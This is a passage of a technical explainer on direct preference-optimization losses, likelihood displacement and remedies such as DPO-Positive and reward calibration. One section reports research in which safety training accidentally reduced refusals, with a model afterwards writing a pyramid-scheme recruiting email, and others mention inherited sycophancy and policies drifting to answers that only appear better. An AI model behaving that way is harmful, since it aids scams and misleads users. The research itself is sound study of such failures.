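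The derivation has a gap. The rejected responses are fixed text in the dataset, so training can change the probabilities of their tokens but not their length. It lowers the probability of the end token along with the others, which makes the policy less likely to stop where the rejected response stops. Shortening could still happen indirectly, if the end token gains some of the probability that other tokens lose, or if the policy generates the responses for the next round of training.

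The same chain rule gives the opposite result for chosen responses, since lengthening one lowers the loss. Answers have no chosen or rejected label when the policy generates them, so the two effects could cancel. SimPO's average answer length grew in three of the four settings, so it shows no sign of truncation either.

### How REFA controls the end token

Gupta and colleagues' remedy is a penalty on stopping early. REFA uses several responses to each prompt and divides them into a set $Y^+$ with above-average rewards and a set $Y^-$ with the rest. With $s(y)$ for β times the average log-probability, and $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the sums of $e^{s(y)}$ over the two sets, the loss is

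$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFA}} = \log\left(1 + g\,\frac{S^-}{S^+}\right) + \lambda\sum_{y} P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\big(T - |y|\big),$$

where $T$ is the length of the longest response to the prompt. With one response in each set, the first term is SimPO with a target margin of $\log g$. The second term penalizes the probability of the end token at the end of every response shorter than $T$. It applies to good and bad responses alike, so it works as a general push towards longer answers.

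How much the penalty matters depends on the settings. Suppose a rejected answer has 300 tokens, 100 fewer than the longest, and the policy is nearly certain to stop where this answer does. If two better and two worse answers all have the same score, the penalty and the preference term both push down the log-probability of the end token. With the published settings for the Mistral base model, the penalty contributes a gradient of 0.005 and the preference term 0.0033. For Llama 3 Instruct, the figures are 0.001 and 0.013, so the penalty probably explains little of REFA's success with that model.

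Gupta and colleagues' main results come from that model. They compare REFA with published SimPO results, but the two projects used different reward models to rank the training answers. Meng and colleagues also ran SimPO with a better reward model than PairRM, and the table includes that run.

| Method, on Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
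| SimPO | PairRM | 44.7% | 40.5% |
| SimPO | ArmoRM | 53.7% | 47.5% |
| REFA, one round | Skywork | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| REFA, three rounds | Skywork | 52.2% | 60.3% |

With the better reward model, SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than REFA, even after REFA's three rounds. REFA's raw win rate was higher, but longer answers tend to raise raw win rates. Over those rounds, the gap between REFA's raw and length-controlled win rates grew from 1 point to 8, which suggests that its answers were getting longer.

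The comparison on UltraFeedback is somewhat fairer because both methods used the same dataset. REFA reached 25.6% on the Llama 3 base model and 22.8% on the Mistral base model, compared with SimPO's 22.0% and 21.5%. REFA also trained on more than two responses per prompt, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the end-token penalty.

The evidence that REFA can control length is stronger. In another version, the penalty discourages stopping before a set token budget and encourages it afterwards. As Gupta and colleagues strengthened the penalty, average answer length approached the budget, for budgets between 128 and 512 tokens. Win rates were highest at moderate strength. Controlling length this way requires no assumption about the URSLA shortcut.

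### Comparing the losses with equal tuning

Most papers that introduce a preference loss report that it beats DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this advantage remains when every method gets the same hyperparameter tuning. They compared eight losses on Llama and Mistral models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each run started from the same SFT model, and they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. They also added a β to ORPO, which originally has none.

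ORPO worked better when SFT was a separate stage than when it was combined with preference training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original one-stage version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained the model with SFT and then used only ORPO's preference term, the win rate was 24.1%, similar to DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered it to 13.4%.

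The presence of a reference model made no consistent difference. Losses that depend on the difference between the two responses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) did better than those that score each response separately. On Arena-Hard, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first four scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the four others between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the eight losses were ranked at random, the chance of these four taking the top four places would be 1 in 70. Within the better group, the differences were no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. On Mistral 7B, SimPO did best on Arena-Hard, while IPO, which uses a reference model, had the best length-controlled win rate.

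The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared on easier tasks and with the smallest model. On TL;DR summaries, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons, SimPO 91.6% and ORPO 90.2%.

A reference model seemed to help when SFT data was scarce. When SFT used only 1% to 5% of the available examples, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. With about 10% or more, every method came close to its best result. This fits the idea that a well-trained starting point can replace some of the restraint that the reference model provides.

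These results come from 2023 and 2024 models trained on fixed datasets, and they are more about answer quality than bias. Still, they make it hard to attribute SimPO's original lead to its lack of a reference model.

### Whether one bias replaces another

The effect of removing the reference model on answer length depends on the loss and the data. CPO removes the reference model's correction for length without replacing it, and its models wrote the longest answers of the methods in the SimPO table in three of four settings. SimPO corrects for length, and with ArmoRM's rankings it also shortened answers. With those rankings, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO's answers averaged 1,777 characters and DPO's 2,000. With the earlier data, SimPO's answers were usually longer than DPO's.

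SimPO and ORPO also replace the reference model's likelihoods with the assumption that equally good answers should have the same average log-probability per token. Suppose two 100-token answers are equally good, but one contains unusual names and figures, so its tokens average a log-probability of −1.3 under the reference model, compared with −1.0 for the other. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy keeps the resulting gap of 30 between the answers' total log-probabilities, whereas SimPO's loss is lowest when the gap is zero. SimPO therefore pushes the policy to make the names and figures as predictable as ordinary prose. HyPO falls in between because it ignores the reference margin only when that margin is negative. Win rates and answer lengths wouldn't show whether this distorts what the policy writes.

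Biases in the labels remain, and SimPO's target margin can strengthen them. In the earlier example of annotators who favored a feature 55% of the time, the reward difference was 0.20. With γ at 1, the SimPO loss is lowest at a difference of 0.37, because the margin pushes the difference further in whichever direction most of the labels favor. None of these losses can distinguish a spurious feature from a good reason to prefer an answer. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, SimPO and ORPO passed on at least as much sycophancy as DPO did.

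## Why the probability of preferred answers can fall

As the earlier worked example showed, the DPO loss can fall even when both responses in a pair become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

Probabilities add up to one, so any total probability lost by the chosen and rejected responses must go to other responses. Displacement is *benign* if those other responses are about as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

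Displacement matters for long answers because the parameter change that makes one answer less likely also affects thousands of similar ones. Any single long answer already has a tiny probability, so if the policy stopped producing it, the difference wouldn't be visible. But if every polite refusal becomes less likely at once, the policy will write something else.

Displacement also differs from the uncorrected rankings described earlier. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen response usually stayed more likely than the rejected one even as its own probability fell.

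### Training on one-token answers

To find out how little it takes to cause displacement, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked the model whether it would say a certain statement. They first ran SFT on 1,000 such prompts, then 100 steps of DPO with β at 0.1. They repeated this up to ten times with different prompts, leaving out runs in which the loss rose at any step.

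The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. Many of the tokens that gained probability were other spellings, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which models treat as separate tokens.

| Model | Chosen, rejected | Largest fall | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of yes | |
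| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Other spellings of no | Yes and other spellings of it |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of yes | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in a preferred answer's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless. By the last step, other spellings of "yes" had gained a combined 0.97 in probability, so the Llama model still agreed with the statement.

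The worrying case is OLMo-1B, which learned to prefer "No" to "Never" and became more likely to answer "Yes". After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three fastest-growing tokens in all eight runs. But by step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the fastest-growing tokens in any run. With IPO instead of DPO, "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25 but was also no longer among the fastest-growing tokens by step 100.

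The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In Llama, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the leading tokens in only one of five runs, and only at step 5. In Gemma, the probability of "yes" rose by less than half a percentage point.

The falls in the table are also measured from a peak that the chosen token reached during training. In four of the six cases (all except OLMo's "No" and Llama's "Yes"), the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than before training. Gemma's "Yes", for example, gained 0.71 overall. These four aren't cases of displacement, because the definition compares the start of training with the end. But ordinary training uses each pair only a few times, not 100, so changes during those 100 steps could still matter in practice.

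The experiment does show that displacement can occur without a large dataset or long answers, so a theory of it has to explain the case of a single pair of tokens.

### When the chosen response loses

A short calculation gives the condition for the chosen response to lose probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so a small step on one pair changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

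$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The first expression minus the second is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap between the responses widens as intended. But the chosen response loses probability if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$.

Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and their inner product is 1.4. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by −0.4 and that of the rejected response by −2.6. The gap between them shifts by 2.2 in favor of the chosen response, even though both become less likely.

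For the chosen response's probability to fall, its gradient and the rejected response's gradient have to point in similar directions, and the rejected response's gradient has to be longer. Similarity alone isn't enough, because the step would be zero if the two gradients were identical. The rejected response's gradient can be longer when that response has more tokens, or when the policy gives its tokens lower probabilities, since a token that already has a probability of 99% contributes very little to the gradient.

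### Which tokens gain

Razin and colleagues worked out what this condition means inside a language model. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the *hidden embedding*. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$, its *unembedding*, and the model's score for that token is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities.

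The theory treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly. Real training adjusts the network that produces them, so this is a simplification, but it makes the gradients easy to write down. For a pair of one-token responses, with $p_w$ and $p_l$ for their probabilities and $\bar W$ for the average unembedding weighted by probability, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

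$$(W_w - \bar W)\cdot(W_w - W_l) \;+\; (1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2.$$

The second term comes from changes in the unembeddings and can't be negative. Any fall must therefore come from the first term, which describes the movement of the hidden embedding. Expanding it gives two contributions that can lower the chosen token's probability:

$$-(1 - p_w + p_l)\; W_w \cdot W_l \;-\; \sum_{z \ne w,\,l} p_z\; W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l).$$

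The inner product $W_w \cdot W_l$ is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The sum is large when the unembeddings of likely tokens outside the pair align with $W_w - W_l$, the direction in which training moves $h$. The larger $W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$ is for a token $z$ outside the pair, the faster its log-probability grows.

A toy model shows how training can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose unembeddings are single numbers that measure agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The preferred answer is "No" and the rejected answer is "Never", so training moves $h$ in the direction $-1 - (-2) = +1$, towards agreement. The table shows the effect of increasing $h$ by 1 while the unembeddings stay fixed.

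| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | +1 | 47% |
| No (chosen) | 80% | −1 | 51% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | −2 | 2% |

The loss has fallen because the preferred answer, "No", is now about 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times. But the easiest way to make "Never" less likely was to make "Yes" more likely.

Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, and Razin and colleagues checked whether this effect could occur in them. They split $W_w - W_l$ into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for all six pairs. For Gemma's "No" and "Never", it was 3.14, compared with 0.16 along "No". Tokens unrelated to "No" could therefore gain substantial probability, but this doesn't show that "Yes" should be one of them. Showing that would require the inner product of $W_w - W_l$ with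 the unembedding of "Yes".

### Longer answers and the CHES score

In longer answers, each token position has its own hidden embedding, but all positions share one set of unembeddings. An update for a token in the rejected response therefore changes predictions throughout the chosen response. The size of the change at each position depends on the inner product of that position's hidden embedding with the one at the rejected token's position.

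The theory adds up these effects over all pairs of positions. Inner products between positions in the chosen response and positions in the rejected one generally lower the chosen response's probability, while those among the chosen response's own positions generally raise it. Each inner product is weighted by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets Razin and colleagues examined.

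They then set every coefficient to 1. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the two responses, this leaves the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes a single pass of the model over the data and no training.

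Setting the coefficients to 1 is drastic, because nearly a third of them may be negative and they carry all the information about which tokens the model got wrong. The theory also covers only the direction of change at one moment. The score's usefulness therefore has to be tested empirically.

### Testing the score

Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES score. From each ranking they took five subsets of 512 pairs, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch and measured how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed.

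On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell during training, in every model tested. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO as the loss.

Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement in the same test. They were edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length) and the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of each response. When Razin and colleagues selected subsets by either measure, the preferred responses gained probability in almost every subset, and the few falls were small. Displacement was concentrated in pairs with high CHES scores, and these results suggest that it was not the normal outcome of a short DPO run on this data.

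The comparison doesn't include a baseline that ranks pairs by how much longer the rejected response is, though. That baseline might have worked nearly as well as CHES, because CHES scores depend heavily on length, while the adjusted edit distance and the last-embedding measure depend on it much less.

### Why long rejected answers score high

Hidden embeddings in current models tend to point in broadly similar directions. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between different UltraFeedback responses were positive. Take the extreme case in which every hidden embedding is the same vector of length 1. The sums $H_w$ and $H_l$ then just count tokens, and the score becomes

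$$\text{CHES} = |y_w|\,\big(|y_l| - |y_w|\big).$$

If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, the score is 10,000. With the labels reversed, it is −20,000.

The real data shows the same tendency. One of the ten highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B has a chosen response of 210 tokens and a rejected response of 425. One of the ten lowest-scoring pairs has a chosen recipe of 508 tokens and a rejected response of 16 tokens, consisting of a title and a statement of confidence.

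This fits the gradient condition, because a longer rejected response usually has the larger gradient. If the two responses share vocabulary and structure, lowering the probability of the long one also lowers the probability of the short one. When the chosen response is longer, the effect of raising its probability usually outweighs the effect of lowering the rejected one's.

Displacement and length are therefore hard to study separately. A developer who discarded pairs with high CHES scores would mostly discard pairs where the shorter answer won. The remaining labels would favor longer answers more strongly, which could worsen the length exploitation described earlier. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues filtered with a length-normalized version of the score, which uses averages of hidden embeddings instead of sums.

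### Models that refuse less after training to refuse

Their most striking result comes from training Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, solely to make the models refuse more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. They always treated a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same kind, the reward model PairRM chose the preferred one.

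After one epoch of DPO on about 370 prompts, both models refused less often.

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO | Change in average log-probability of chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell similarly on held-out prompts. In one case, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

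Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, much like the pair "No" and "Never". Training with this loss raises the probability of one refusal relative to the other, which can happen even while both become less likely. The length-normalized CHES score is consistent with this explanation, since pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

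Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and the results only partly fit this explanation. In both cases, the chosen responses became less likely and refusal rates fell. That is expected for pairs of refusals. But if displacement simply moved probability to the opposite kind of answer, training on pairs of non-refusals should have made the models refuse more. Perhaps the chosen non-refusals lost probability to other non-refusals. Or many kinds of fine-tuning may easily weaken a model's tendency to refuse, as earlier studies of SFT on harmless data had found.

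The learning rate may also have contributed. Razin and colleagues ran this experiment at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the highest of five rates that still gave stable training and 50 times the rate in their other experiments. They also trained on pairs that contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, written by various other models. The chosen responses then became more likely, and the model did not lose its refusals. This supports the idea that the contrast within a pair matters, but these runs also used a lower learning rate and different text.

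A fall in the chosen responses' probability doesn't by itself predict the harm. When Razin and colleagues kept only the pairs with the lowest CHES scores, refusal rates rose even though the chosen responses still lost probability (−45.7 in Gemma and −27.7 in Llama). The effect on refusals depended on which answers gained probability.

### Other explanations

Researchers had proposed several other causes before this, and Razin and colleagues compare them with their own results.

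By their account, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to* $Q^{\ast}$, attributed displacement to the SFT stage before DPO. There is a simple argument for this. If SFT has taught the reference model to write responses distributed exactly like the chosen ones, the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

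which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. SFT has already made these responses as likely as they can be on average, so any change makes them less likely. In terms of gradients, SFT makes the chosen tokens easier to predict, which shrinks $g_w$.

This explanation predicts less displacement in models that skip SFT, and the one-token experiments give it mixed support. Without SFT, the largest fall in the probability of OLMo's "No" was 0.13, compared with 0.84 with SFT. But the probability of Llama's "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10, and that of Gemma's "Yes" fell further than it had with SFT. So SFT can make displacement worse, but displacement can also happen without it.

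*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) showed in controlled settings that pairs with nearly identical text, such as two solutions that differ in one number, can cause displacement. Its account predicts that a small edit distance should go with a large fall, but on UltraFeedback it didn't. The two findings are compatible because UltraFeedback's responses come from different models, so even its most similar pairs may differ far more than those in the controlled tests. Nearly identical text also makes the two gradients similar, which is only half of the condition for a fall.

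Tajwar and colleagues (2024) pointed to limited model capacity and interference between training examples as causes. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single pair has neither problem, yet it still showed displacement. Interference can make displacement worse, though. Suppose the chosen answer to one prompt is "Sure", while another training example teaches the model to prefer "Yes" to "No". If the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, "Yes" will become more likely on both, partly at the expense of "Sure". In the subset of prompts that Razin and colleagues used, the inner products between prompt embeddings were all positive.

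Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed the *squeezing effect*, in which lowering the probability of one token shifts most of the freed probability to tokens that are already likely. With the hidden embedding fixed, a step that pushes down the rejected token raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows one such step on four tokens, first alone and then combined with the upward push on the chosen token.

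| Token | Before | Push down the rejected token only | Push on both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% | 40% |
| B (chosen) | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With only the downward push, the chosen token drops from 30% to 25%, although nothing pushed on it directly. Adding the upward push more than makes up for this drop. Razin and colleagues proved that, for a single pair of tokens with a fixed hidden embedding, the chosen token can't lose probability. The squeezing effect therefore can't explain displacement in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland analyzed it.

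The squeezing effect might still play a part in longer answers. Once two responses diverge, the later tokens of the rejected one follow text that doesn't appear in the chosen one. At those positions the loss lowers the probability of the rejected tokens without raising that of the chosen ones, so probability can collect on whatever continuation the policy already favors. This would be most severe when the rejected text is already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly traces the effect in models that handle images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses that contribute an oversized gradient even though the loss on the pair is small. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a large margin, but according to this analysis the reduction is often too weak. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis to GRPO, so the problem may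 not be limited to losses on pairs.

| Explanation | Chosen responses should lose most when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior SFT | the model has just learned to imitate them | Models without SFT also show displacement |
| Nearly identical text | the two responses differ in a few words | Edit distance didn't predict it on UltraFeedback |
| Squeezing effect | the rejected response is already very unlikely | The upward push cancels it in the simplest case |
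| Embedding similarity | the responses have similar embeddings and the rejected one is longer | No comparison with length alone |

The embedding theory has the best direct support, because its prediction about ordinary preference data was correct when tested. But the explanations are mostly compatible. SFT, length and implausible rejected text all affect the relative size of the two gradients, while similar wording and similar embeddings affect whether those gradients point the same way.

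Researchers still treat displacement as unresolved. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a critical issue for direct alignment methods and links it to pairs whose responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model. This is a looser similarity than the one CHES measures, since two answers can be equally likely without having anything else in common.

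### When the fall is harmless

Even a perfectly trained policy can make the chosen responses less likely. Suppose the reference model writes both responses in each pair, the rewards of its answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, and annotators choose according to Bradley–Terry. Let $v$ be the variance of $r/\beta$. For small rewards, the optimal policy from the RLHF derivation changes the average log-probabilities by about

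$$\text{chosen: } -\frac{(1-\beta)\,v}{2}, \qquad \text{rejected: } -\frac{(1+\beta)\,v}{2}.$$

Both changes are negative whenever β is below 1. If β is 0.1 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, $v$ is 9, so the log-probability of the chosen responses falls by about 4 and that of the rejected ones by about 5.

This isn't a failure, because the chosen response is only the better of two samples, while a policy with a low β concentrates on answers better than nearly all samples. In this example, the policy's average reward is three standard deviations above the reference model's. The calculation assumes that the reward is accurate for such rare answers, which annotators have hardly ever compared. If it isn't, the policy may shift probability to answers that only appear better.

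A developer who sees the log-probability of the chosen answer fall during training can't tell from this alone whether something has gone wrong. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement there is usually benign. A question about gardening, for example, has many good answers, so it does no harm if some become less likely and others more likely.

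Displacement is more likely to do harm when few answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues suggest that the drop in mathematical accuracy after DPO, such as the fall on GSM8K described earlier, could be catastrophic displacement, because most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. This is plausible but not certain, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one wording can fall without the policy making more mistakes.

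### Where the probability goes

For one-token answers, the theory predicts which tokens gain probability. For longer answers, its formula depends on how a candidate's hidden embeddings line up with those of the chosen and rejected responses, but the signs of the coefficients are hard to know in advance, so Razin and colleagues don't predict which kinds of answer will gain probability in general. They could classify displacement in the refusal experiment because every answer was either a refusal or not. Nobody has a comparable way to classify answers to open-ended questions, which can become vaguer, longer or more flattering while remaining acceptable.

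The downward push may also have its main effect outside the training data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO gradient into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. On material like the training data, the upward part had most of the effect, and the downward part had no clear effect on the final model. On unfamiliar material, the downward part shaped the outcome later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalize better than SFT, so the push that causes displacement could also produce some of DPO's benefits. These results also mean that tracking the log-probabilities of the training pairs could miss the most important changes. Finding those changes requires sampling answers from the policy, including answers to prompts unlike those in the preference data.

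## Ways to stop the fall in probability

Remedies for likelihood displacement change either the loss or the preference pairs. Most changes to the loss in effect add some imitation of the chosen response to DPO. This keeps the chosen response's probability up, but it doesn't reliably produce better answers.

### One update with two weights

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, start from a simple fact about the gradient. If a loss depends only on the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses, a training step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

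$$d_w\, g_w - d_l\, g_l,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The model and the data determine the gradients, and the loss determines only the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$. In DPO both weights equal $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. They call this an *incentive-score decomposition*, because "score" is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability.

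The decomposition gives a condition for the outcome everyone wants, in which the rejected response loses probability and the chosen one doesn't. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the ratio of the weights has to satisfy

$$\frac{g_w \cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}.$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. Below it both responses lose probability, and above it both gain. In the earlier example, $g_w$ had length 1, $g_l$ had length 2 and their inner product was 1.4, so the band runs from 1.4 to about 2.9. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band, so both responses lose probability. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike. It accounts only for how training on a pair changes that pair's own probabilities, not for the effects of other training examples.

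The same step can also be written as

$$d_l\,(g_w - g_l) + (d_w - d_l)\, g_w.$$

The first part is a DPO step. The second is an SFT step on the chosen response, since moving along $g_w$ makes that response more likely. Any loss that gives the chosen response the larger weight therefore includes an SFT step, even if its formula has no SFT term.

### Adding a term for the chosen response

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss to the DPO loss:

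$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Adding an SFT term with weight λ raises $d_w$ by λ and leaves $d_l$ unchanged. With β and λ both at 0.1, the ratio of $d_w$ to $d_l$ is 3 at the start of training. The ratio then grows because the DPO weight shrinks as the margin widens, while the SFT weight stays constant. At a margin of 4 the ratio is about 57, so training on that pair is almost entirely imitation of the preferred response. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that in CPO, which has an SFT term but no reference model, the ratio often reached or exceeded the upper edge of the band, and both responses became more likely.

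DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, applies the extra push only when the chosen response needs it. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the log-ratios of the two responses to the reference model, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a_w - a_l - \lambda\max(0, -a_w)\big]\Big).$$

While the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. Once the response's probability falls below that level, the ratio of the weights jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$. Unlike the SFT term's effect, the penalty's effect shrinks as the loss falls, because the penalty is inside the logistic function.

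### Shrinking the rejected side

DPO-Shift works from the other end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta a_w - f\beta a_l\big).$$

The ratio of the weights becomes $1/f$. At the start of training, a small step with this loss changes the chosen log-probability and the margin, relative to a DPO step, in proportion to

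$$\text{chosen: } (1-f)\; g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{margin: } (1-f)\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The first expression is positive whenever the gradients are aligned. The second is usually negative, so raising the probability of the chosen response reduces the margin. Yang, Jiang and colleagues checked the signs on UltraFeedback test pairs with an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. The first expression was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%.

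The DPO-Shift paper recommends keeping $f$ fairly close to 1, so that the margin shrinks only slightly. But an $f$ of 0.95 raises the ratio only to 1.05, which stops the fall only in pairs already near the edge of the band. The example pair would need an $f$ of 0.71 or less. The paper reports that DPO-Shift beat DPO on MT-Bench and in a win-rate comparison designed for the purpose.

Chen, Wu and colleagues propose *reward calibration*, which adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. It rescales the two gradients so that the ratio equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale. To save computation, it estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer and averages them over recent steps.

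The table shows each method applied to the example pair, with DPO's weights set to 1. The SFT row is for the start of training, with β and λ both set to 0.1. The DPO-Positive row is for a point after the chosen response has fallen below its reference level, with λ set to 1.

| Method | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
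| DPO | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | −2.6 | +2.2 |
| DPO with SFT term | 3 | 1 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| DPO-Positive | 2 | 1 | +0.6 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.02 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Reward calibration | 1.41 | 0.71 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.3 |

All four remedies stop the fall, and all four widen the gap more slowly than DPO does.

The benchmark evidence for reward calibration is uneven. On Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average score over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but the score without calibration is hard to believe. The model trained without it got 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%, yet solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks also match, to two decimal places, those of a model that was trained with a different loss and solved no GSM8K problems. Either training or evaluation went wrong, or some figures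 are in the wrong row. On Qwen2.5 7B, where DPO hadn't failed, calibration added 0.5 points.

Calibration helped Pythia 2.8B more, and its calibrated DPO version won about 71% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. But that model's learning rate was over 100 times that of the others, which may have caused more damage for calibration to repair.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back to the RLHF objective and replace its KL penalty. With $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, a more general penalty is the average of $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses. (This $f$ is a function, unrelated to the factor in DPO-Shift.) The derivation of DPO then leads to

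$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence and the ordinary DPO loss. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary. As long as $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity, because the optimal policy then gives every response a positive probability.

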